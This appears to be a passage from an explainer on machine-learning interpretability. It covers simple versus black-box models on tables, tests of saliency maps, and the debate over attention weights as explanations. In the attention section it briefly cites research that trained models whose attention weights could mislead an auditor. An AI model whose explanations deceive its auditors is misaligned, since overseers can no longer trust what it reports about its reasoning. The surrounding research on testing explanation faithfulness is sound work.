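The proof needs assumptions about how well simple models approximate complex ones, and "simple" in the mathematics can mean a polynomial of lower degree, which a judge may still be unable to follow. Proving that a good simple model exists also doesn't show how to find it. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021) suggests running several very different algorithms on the data as a practical check. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model is worth looking for. The Broward County data clearly meet this condition.

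### Images, text and harder tables

In images and text, a single pixel or letter means little by itself, so a short rule list about pixels has almost no chance of recognising a tumour. Rudin accepted that deep learning had brought major gains in accuracy on images, and argued only that designers could build some interpretability into the networks.

The accuracy gap also varies widely between tables. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven tables by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On five of them, either logistic regression or a decision tree came within 0.05 of XGBoost, which combines many small trees. On the other two, the better of these two simple models trailed by 0.10 and 0.19. On one of these, logistic regression scored 0.476 against 0.942. A neural network containing a sparse autoencoder closed most of the larger gap, but it counts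 as interpretable only if people accept the labels on its internal features. Moshkovitz and colleagues question such labels for methods of this kind in general.

A broader comparison is Erickson, Purucker and colleagues' *TabArena* (2025), which tested 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen tables, including several on credit and medicine. It ranks them by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The Explainable Boosting Machine, or EBM, is a later version of Caruana's additive model. These are some of the results after tuning each method and blending several versions of it:

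| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

The EBM did better than the random forest, so a readable model can beat a black box across many tables. But its rating implies that it would lose to the top neural network on about five tables out of six. The last column is also needed because Elo ignores the size of each win. On tables with two possible outcomes, Erickson and colleagues measured error as 1 minus the AUC. An EBM with an AUC of 0.80 has an error of 0.20, and cutting that by 14.4% would raise the AUC to about 0.83. That gain could be worth having in a hospital, but the 14.4% is measured against whichever method did best on each table.

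### Tabular foundation models

The gap has since widened. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. Given the bank's past cases and a new applicant, it predicts the outcome without further training. In 2025 TabPFNv2, a model of this kind, already led TabArena on tables with up to 10,000 training rows. In May 2026 *TabPFN-3* reported that the strongest version of TabPFNv2's successor was more than 200 Elo points ahead of every method outside the TabPFN family.

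Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) describes a model with 220 million adjustable weights that accepts tables of up to a million rows. The model ranked first on TabArena, where foundation models and automated systems that tune and combine many models now fill the top ten. Prior Labs also used a harder benchmark that includes predictions for later periods and for groups missing from the training data, such as a new hospital. Carefully tuned conventional neural networks, which are also black boxes, still did best on those tasks and on very large tables.

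Rudin objects that benchmarks like these compare methods on a fixed table, whereas real developers can read a model, notice something wrong with the data, fix it and train again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, changing the algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, while reprocessing the data after interpreting the results helped much more. TabArena does not measure such gains, since its tests leave out work on improving the features. However, a bank could use an interpretable model to clean its data and then give the cleaned data to TabPFN. Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason to build an interpretable model, but not necessarily to use it for the final predictions.

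Some researchers are trying to make the predictions of foundation models interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a model that bases its predictions explicitly on past cases. It also describes an earlier system, GAMformer, that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

For now, Rudin's claim holds best for tables with a modest number of meaningful features and outcomes that nobody can predict very well, such as rearrest and some credit and clinical risks. It does not hold for images or free text, and it no longer holds for tables in general. Even where it holds, developers may have to try several interpretable methods. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 of them on 216 tables. EBMs and a method that searches for short formulas usually did best at predicting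 quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most of the high-stakes cases in this dispute, there was no stable ranking, and a table's properties gave little indication of which method would do best. A bank that tries one rule list and finds it inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs a black box. It could use a foundation model to find out what accuracy is possible on its records, then see how close an interpretable model can get.

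## Experiments that tested saliency maps

Interpretable models are least competitive on images, so anyone who wants to know why an image classifier gave a particular answer will probably look at a saliency map. These maps are hard to check because nobody knows in advance what the correct map looks like. If a map of a chest scan highlights the tumour, the network may have used the tumour, or the method may highlight anything with a sharp outline. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that researchers would not need a method to estimate which inputs matter to a network if they already knew.

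From 2017, researchers tested saliency maps by changing the images, the network or the training data in ways that let them predict what a faithful map should show.

### Shifting every input by a constant

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues made a change that should have had no effect. Suppose, for example, that a model computes *f* = 2*a* − *b*, so its output for *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 is −1. The derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are 2 and −1. Gradient-times-input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, giving 2 and −3.

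Suppose someone measures *a* on a scale with a lower zero, so that every value is 1 higher, and subtracts 2 from the output to compensate. The same case becomes (2, 3), and the new model computes 2 × 2 − 3 − 2 = −1. The two models give the same output in every case and have the same derivatives. But gradient-times-input now gives 4 and −3, so the credit for *a* has doubled.

Kindermans and colleagues compared saliency maps for two versions of a network that reads handwritten digits. One version took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with the constants in its first layer adjusted to compensate. Both were right 98.3% of the time. Plain derivatives and Guided Backprop, which discards negative derivatives as it works back through the network, each gave the same maps for both versions. Gradient-times-input gave different maps.

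Integrated gradients gave mixed results. This method averages the derivatives along a straight path from a reference image to the actual image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. The maps matched when the reference was a black image in both versions, but not when it was an image of zeros, because zero means black in one version and white in the other. A black reference is not a general solution. When the researchers shifted the inputs by a hand-drawn cat instead of a constant, the cat appeared in the explanation of a digit.

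One could defend these methods by arguing that they explain a prediction relative to a reference, so changing the reference changes what they explain. The arithmetic is consistent, but someone who sees only the heat map cannot tell which reference it depends on.

### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) destroyed what a trained photo classifier had learned by replacing its weights with random numbers. They started at the output layer and worked down, drawing new maps after each step. In a separate test, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

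In a separate test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. They noted that if a map stays the same after diagnoses are randomly assigned to scans, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses.

Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in several ways. One was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pixels in each map by value and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They computed it with and without the values' plus and minus signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares images patch by patch, and a comparison of edge directions.

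| Method | Map after randomizing the weights | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain derivatives | Changes | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, becoming more disconnected |
| Guided Backprop | Barely changes | Changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the digit |
| Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input | Looks similar, but the signs no longer match | Signs change, but the digit is still visible |

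Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backprop map, also barely changed when the weights did.

The result in the last row of the table happens because both methods multiply derivatives by the input. Background pixels in a digit image are zero, so the product there is zero whatever the derivatives are, and the outline of the digit survives even if the derivatives are random. Only the signs depend on the network. Sundararajan and Taly, who helped invent integrated gradients, replied that the method passes the test if researchers compare the signed maps.

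The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this can happen in a network with a single layer of small filters. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random. They warned that a person who sees the outline of a bird beside the word "bird" can easily mistake the outline for an explanation.

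### What the randomization test measures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depends on the choice of images. The digit is the only object in a digit image, so a random network may respond to it. A trained network also responds to it, because the digit determines the answer. Even a perfectly faithful method could therefore produce similar maps for both networks.

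Researchers designed tasks in which the right map would differ from a random network's. In one, each picture joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a fixed group of five, in this case the espresso. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

These examples show that Guided Backprop maps depend on the model in some tasks. But on ordinary photographs with one central object, such a map may look the same whether or not the network has learned anything, so it is weak evidence there. Yona and Greenfeld agreed that nobody should use a method whose maps don't depend on the model, but concluded that the test was too weak to choose between methods, because plain derivatives and Guided Backprop both passed on their tasks.

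Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is that noisy maps get good scores. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is 0 and so, nearly, is the factor. The test rewards low similarity, so a method that drew random dots would do extremely well. Plain derivatives of deep networks are noisy, which helps to explain their good results.

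The second problem is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no change higher up can make the network respond to it, and a faithful map should leave it blank before and after the randomization. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to remain important. If one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and the more active group's total contribution to a randomized unit above is positive, then by a theorem in the paper the weaker group's contribution has only about a 3% chance of being larger. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomizing one layer may hardly affect the output.

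Binder and colleagues compared the ranking with an occlusion test, in which they replaced the regions a map ranked highest with blurred copies and measured how far the network's score fell. Guided Backprop did much better than plain derivatives, although the randomization test had ranked them the other way round. They recommended using randomization only to check whether a map responds to the model at all, not to rank the methods that pass, which seems right. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the tests and found that every method that left the derivatives unmodified was sensitive to randomization, so the basic check still separates those methods from Guided Backprop on standard tasks.

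### Removing pixels and retraining

Occlusion also has a weakness, because a network may fail on a damaged image simply because it has never seen one like it. To measure this effect, Hooker and colleagues deleted 90% of the pixels at random from images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged images still contained most of the information, and the first network had failed mainly because they were unfamiliar.

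Their benchmark, remove-and-retrain, therefore includes training. In every training and test image, it replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better ranking. The researchers removed between 10% and 90% of the pixels, trained five networks for each setting, and used three collections of photographs. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector.

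Plain derivatives, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking at every level of removal. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, did no better. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image.

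The benchmark has its own weakness, because the retrained network is not the one the maps were meant to explain. Suppose a loan model receives income in both pounds and euros but uses only the pounds column. A faithful explanation gives that column all the credit. If researchers delete the column and retrain, the new model will use the euros column and be just as accurate, so the explanation will look worthless. Neighbouring pixels carry much the same information, so this problem arises routinely with images.

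Hooker and colleagues recognized the difficulty. They answered that accuracy should fall sharply once all the redundant features are gone, so they tested several levels of removal. In a trial with 16 artificial features, four of them informative, they ranked the informative ones last. With retraining, accuracy held up until 75% of the features were gone, as it should have. Without retraining, it fell early, which made the worst possible ranking look good. The trial shows that retraining fixes one problem, but it does not show that the new network relies on the same pixels as the old one. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the benchmark has a persistent bias related to how blurry a map is. A poor score is therefore a reason to doubt a map, but it does not prove that the map misdescribes the original network.

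### Small changes to the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered the image instead of the network. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and looked for imperceptible changes that would alter the saliency map but not the predicted class. In one case, the network still recognized a trailer truck, but the map now highlighted a cloud above it.

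When the researchers randomly raised or lowered the brightness of every pixel by 8 units, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average. Deliberately chosen changes altered the maps more. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured this instability for LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. For an input *x* with explanation *e*(*x*), they searched nearby inputs *x*′ for the largest value of

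‖*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*′)‖ / ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

which is the change in the explanation divided by the change in the input. In one example, a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost identical copy 0.7307, but the two saliency maps looked very different. LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a simple linear classifier but were generally less stable than the gradient methods.

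Ghorbani and colleagues themselves rejected the conclusion that the maps are wrong. Correct maps can differ sharply between nearly identical inputs, as in a model that outputs the larger of two features, *a* and *b*. At (1.00, 0.99) the output is 1, and a small change in *a* would affect it but a small change in *b* would not, so the derivatives are 1 and 0. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1, but the derivatives are 0 and 1. The ratio on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure is 100. Both explanations are correct because a saliency map measures sensitivity at one exact point, and in a deep network that sensitivity can change abruptly.

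Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) supported this defence in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* by proving that smoother models guarantee a minimum level of stability for SHAP and some other methods. The defence is weaker for LIME on images. LIME assigns importance to whole patches, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought this made it particularly sensitive to small changes in the input.

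How much stability matters depends on the purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that an engineer debugging a network may want to see every influence, including unstable ones. Someone who hopes to learn about the world from the network needs patterns that hold across similar cases, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a stable explanation would not be enough, because a network can predict outcomes accurately without working as the phenomenon does. The problem is more immediate for a doctor, who may see one part of a scan highlighted and look for the same feature in the next patient. If the network is unstable, even a correct map gives no assurance that the feature will matter there.

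### Methods that disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one explanation treated a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another treated it as a reason to approve it.

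The interviewees cared more about the top features, their order and their signs than about the exact numbers, so Krishna and colleagues based their measures on these three properties. Suppose one method ranks missed payments first, income second and debts third, while another ranks income first, missed payments second and postcode third. The methods share two of their top three features, so their feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is 0.

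For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP largely agreed on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

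Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, since a derivative and a Shapley value can be correct answers to different questions. But a data scientist who wants to know what mattered still has to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know what to do.

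*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much they agree. This could reduce confusion for users, but agreement is not evidence of faithfulness. In the COMPAS experiments, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients consistently agreed, but their formulas are closely related, so they can have the same faults.

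### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

A more practical test is whether explanations reveal that a network relies on something it should not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted misleading cues in training images and confirmed that the resulting networks relied on them, so they knew what a correct explanation should show. They then tested three types of explanation, assuming the user did not know the cue. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions could also indicate that a network used a cue when it did not.

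This qualifies the success stories about the word "portable" in X-rays and the word "Posting" in newsgroup messages, where a person could recognize the cue as irrelevant as soon as the explanation pointed to it. A slight blur is less obvious to a viewer. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different measure, designed to compare all types of explanation, and concludes more hopefully that some may be effective at finding unknown cues.

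### Randomization tests of newer tools

Researchers still use the 2018 randomization test on new image models. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a network designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes. Randomizing the weights changed the network's saliency maps considerably, so the maps passed the test.

The same idea has produced a more troubling result for the sparse autoencoders used in mechanistic interpretability. Researchers often score an autoencoder's dictionary entries automatically. Typically, a language model reads passages that activate an entry, writes a label for it, and uses the label to predict which other passages will activate it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores fail to separate trained transformers (the type of network behind language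 models) from transformers with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

The reason is probably the same as for BERT with random weights, whose activity still contained some information about the input. For example, an entry that responds to words ending in "-ing" could get a clear label and a high score even though the network has learned nothing about language.

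## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

By 2019, most neural networks that process text included an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight while the network computes its answer. These weights seemed to offer an easier way to find out which words mattered, because researchers could read them from the model's own calculation instead of running a separate method such as LIME. Many researchers displayed the weights as heat maps and treated the words with the highest weights as the reasons for the prediction.

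### How attention works

Suppose a network has to decide whether a film review is positive, and the review reads "The film was a waste of time." An encoder first turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Most of the 2019 experiments used a BiLSTM, an encoder that reads the text both forwards and backwards, so each word's hidden state also carries information about the words around it. The attention mechanism scores the hidden states and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The weights here are invented:

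| The | film | was | a | waste | of | time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The network multiplies each hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. A final layer turns the total into a score, and the score into a probability that the review is positive. The score is a linear function of the total, so it equals Σ *α*ₜ*c*ₜ, where *α*ₜ is the weight of word *t* and *c*ₜ is the score its hidden state would get alone.

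In this formula, the weights affect the score only when *c* differs between words. If "waste" has *c* = −5 and every other word has 0, the score is 0.60 × −5 = −3, or a 5% chance that the review is positive. Swapping the weights of "waste" and "was" changes the score to −0.25 and the chance to 44%. But the encoder may have spread the negative sentiment through the whole sentence, so that every hidden state has *c* = −3. In that case any set of weights gives 5%, and the heat map over "waste" doesn't show what the prediction depended on.

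### Weak correlations and interchangeable weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of real networks. Wallace had presented attention as a source of interpretability in earlier work. They reasoned that weights that explain predictions should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights should lead to different predictions. The tasks included judging film reviews, sorting news, finding diagnoses in hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about short texts.

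They compared the attention weights with derivatives and with the change in output when they deleted each word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.44 means that the two measures agree on the order of 72% of pairs. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the two classes.

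| Task | BiLSTM: attention and derivatives | BiLSTM: attention and deletion | Encoder that treats each word separately: attention and derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 0.43–0.44 | 0.34 | 0.67–0.68 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.07–0.21 | 0.06–0.20 | 0.75–0.79 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.40–0.42 | 0.41–0.45 | 0.75 |
| Questions that need two facts | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.68 |

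Jain and Wallace did not treat derivatives as ground truth, and they admitted that nobody knows how high the correlation should be. Explanation methods often disagree, as *Order in the Court* (2021) also found, so a low τ does not show which measure is wrong. The last column is more informative: attention agreed fairly well with derivatives when each hidden state described a single word, and much less well when the encoder mixed the words together.

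In another experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They often found weights whose Jensen–Shannon divergence from the originals was close to the maximum of about 0.69. For one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the classifier gave the review a 1% chance of being positive with either set.

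Diabetes was an exception. When the network had found signs of the disease, shuffling the weights changed its output considerably, probably because a few words in the summary determined the prediction. In other cases, a high weight on a word was poor evidence that the prediction depended on attending to that word.

### Removing the most-attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention. They asked only whether the weights ranked the hidden states by their importance to the final layer, and ignored how the encoder had mixed the words in those states. To remove a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. They tested networks that sorted questions into ten topics or predicted the ratings that came with reviews.

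Some of the networks computed attention over sentences, typically ten or fewer. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removing the most-attended sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision. When only one of the two removals changed it, it was usually the removal of the most-attended sentence. Even if attention ranked the sentences faithfully, one would expect some of these unchanged decisions, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

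Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, from the highest weight down, until the decision changed. They compared this order with one based on derivatives, meaning how fast the decision score changed with each weight. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Ranking by attention usually took fewer removals than a random order. But for every network with an encoder, the documents where derivatives changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks that attended to hundreds of words, the decision often stayed the same until most of the words were removed.

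The encoder mattered here too. Decisions changed much sooner when the encoder combined each word only with its close neighbours. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as derivatives or better. Both 2019 papers thus support a narrower claim than "attention is not explanation", namely that attention is least reliable when the encoder has already combined information from different words.

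### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the layer that computes them and searched separately for each text. The network reduces a film review, which averages 179 words, to a single number, so one would expect many sets of weights to give the same result. But there may be no trained model that would produce those weights across a whole collection of reviews.

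They also argued that attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation". Several explanations can be true together, as when a lender has two sufficient reasons to refuse a loan. But alternative weights on "was" are evidence that the output was insensitive to the weights, and hardly a second reason to call a review negative. That insensitivity is a problem for anyone who uses the weights to identify the words responsible for the output.

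Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested a network whose attention weights were always equal. On two news tasks it did almost as well as a network with learned attention, so they dropped those tasks because there was little point in asking whether an unnecessary component explained anything. They also trained eight ordinary networks from different random starting points. The weights for patients without diabetes varied widely between these networks, which made Jain and Wallace's different weights look less remarkable.

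Next, they copied the BiLSTM's weights into a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. Finally, they trained an adversary, a complete model that imitates the original's predictions with different attention. For each text, training minimized

(difference in predictions) − λ × (difference in attention weights),

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on changing the weights. The table gives F1 scores.

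| Network and weights | Diabetes | Type of anaemia | Sentences from film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
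| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter partly confirmed Jain and Wallace's claim. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative attention weights separately for each input, which exaggerated how freely the weights could change. But on all four tasks, Wiegreffe and Pinter found a whole model with about the original F1 score whose attention weights diverged from the original ones by an average of between 0.41 and 0.51. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019), written in parallel, trained models whose attention weights could mislead an auditor.

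The simple network's results support attention in one limited respect, since they indicate that ordinary training leads it to informative words. On long film reviews, the adversary used for this test was as accurate as the original (0.905), yet the simple network did worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. However, the BiLSTM may not have relied on the words that are informative to another classifier, so the test doesn't establish that the weights are faithful.

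### Faithfulness by degree

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights count as explanations depends on whether people want plausible explanations or faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg developed this distinction the next year, and regarded a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge mistakes it for the real basis of a prediction about reoffending. A heat map over "waste" is highly plausible, but its appeal to readers is not evidence that it is faithful.

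Jacovi and Goldberg then identified the assumptions behind tests of faithfulness:

- **Models.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary relies on this, since it counts against attention that two matching models have different weights.
- **Predictions.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jain and Wallace's search for different weights behind the same prediction relies on this.
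- **Linearity.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. Removal tests such as Serrano and Smith's rely on this.

None of these assumptions holds in general. For example, two loan programs could always make the same decisions even though one adds up points and the other looks up the answers in a stored table. In the phrase "not bad", the effect of "not" depends on "bad". Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumptions without endorsing them and left their merits for later debate.

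Since they doubted that any explanation could be perfectly faithful, they also thought searching for counterexamples was unproductive. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful explanations are for a particular model and task, or group of inputs. The 2019 results already fit this approach, since attention looks considerably more trustworthy for texts about patients the network classed as diabetic than for most other texts.

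Jacovi and Goldberg also had a warning for Rudin's side of the argument. Some researchers had called attention inherently interpretable, so Jacovi and Goldberg wanted claims of inherent interpretability to face the same tests as post-hoc methods. Such testing matters less for a three-line rule list, which people can check by reading, than for a neural network with one readable part.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formally defines faithfulness as a matter of degree. An attribution is faithful relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance if it predicts the interventions' effects within that tolerance and the model was trained to handle inputs or states altered in that way. By this standard, Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights would not be a valid test, because the networks were never trained with them. Deleting words from the input would also be invalid unless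 training had included incomplete texts.

### Attention in transformers

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concluded that the debate had not settled whether attention is interpretable. By then most researchers were using transformers, where attention is harder to interpret. A transformer has many layers, each with many attention heads that compute their own weights. A model with 32 layers and 36 heads per layer produces 1,152 sets of weights for each new word. Users often average these sets into one map.

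Attention weights also leave out the length of the vectors they multiply. A word with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a word with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, about eight times as much. Transformers also tend to put a large share of attention on the first few words of a text regardless of what those words mean, a pattern known as an attention sink.

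*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives a clear example of the mismatch between attention and effect, in a transformer that solves a number theory problem from a numbered list of inputs. Attention weights correctly indicated that the prime-numbered positions mattered, but not which of them mattered most. Position 31 received almost no attention, yet it had the largest effect when the researchers intervened on the network's activity. Position 11 was one of the two most attended positions but not among the ten with the largest effects.

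In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone who wants to find the relevant words should use attention when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Their implied advice to use saliency methods instead was reasonable for the classifiers of 2019, where gradients usually did better than attention, but it has held up less well for language models.

In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built cases where they knew the right explanation. They gave a model a passage containing a false statement, such as the claim that the Welsh football club Newport County has its headquarters in Ankara. If the model answered "Ankara" when it would have answered "Newport" from memory, it must have used the passage, so a faithful map should highlight it. Across five language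 models, both attention maps and integrated gradients did poorly in most situations. Maps based on attention heads that interventions had shown to be important did best, but every method got worse as the passages grew longer.

Picking the right heads can therefore rescue some of the information in attention. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give each head a coefficient and score a piece of text by

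Σ (coefficient of the head) × (attention the head gives to that piece).

They learn the coefficients from 2,000 examples, hiding random parts of each text 32 times and recording how the probability of the model's answer changes. In one example, a model had to find the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head attended to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while other heads attended to unrelated words. A plain average of the heads ranked an apparently arbitrary word highest.

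On new texts, the learned scores predicted the effect of removing text about as well as methods that need at least 32 extra runs of the model per answer. Plain averages were quite inaccurate for one of the models. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to regions of an image. These scores are faithful in the graded sense because they predict what happens when part of the input is missing, but they need removal experiments to calibrate them first.

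Increasing attention directly has had little effect. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention that four small language models gave to articles, prepositions and punctuation. Two models predicted no better, one seemed to get worse and one had mixed results. They called average attention "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The evidence is limited. A reported rise of 24% took the average weight only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they confirmed the increase only for words five positions away but measured its effects at longer distances.

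Many researchers now intervene on whole heads instead of reading their weights, a change that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces partly to the 2019 papers. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) used simple yes-or-no prompts to find eight heads that affected how a model counted evidence. They then disabled those heads on a different task, where the model read several reports and had to say which state more of them supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads in the same layers, which is evidence about what the heads do that a heat map of their weights could not have provided.

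Researchers still use attention maps as partial explanations. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends them with Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument, but also removes the most-attended sentences of a legal case to see whether the prediction changes.

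## Written reasons generated by models, and tests of whether they were the real ones

A heat map over the word "waste" shows readers where to look but not why the word mattered. Since 2016, researchers have also built models that give reasons as text, called rationales. A rationale can be extracted, meaning it consists of words picked out of the input, or written as a new sentence, such as "The reviewer found the film too long." Lipton had already warned, with his example of machine-written game commentary, that such sentences could be plausible without being accurate.

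### Rationales picked out of the input

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, divided a model into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and chooses some of the words. A predictor then sees only those words and makes the prediction. Nobody marks the right words in advance. Instead, training keeps the following cost small:

(prediction error)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

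The last term favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ for beer reviews, so the penalty for selecting one seven-word phrase from the middle of a review is 11λ₁, with 7λ₁ for the words and 4λ₁ for the two switches. Seven scattered words need fourteen switches, which raises the penalty to 35λ₁.

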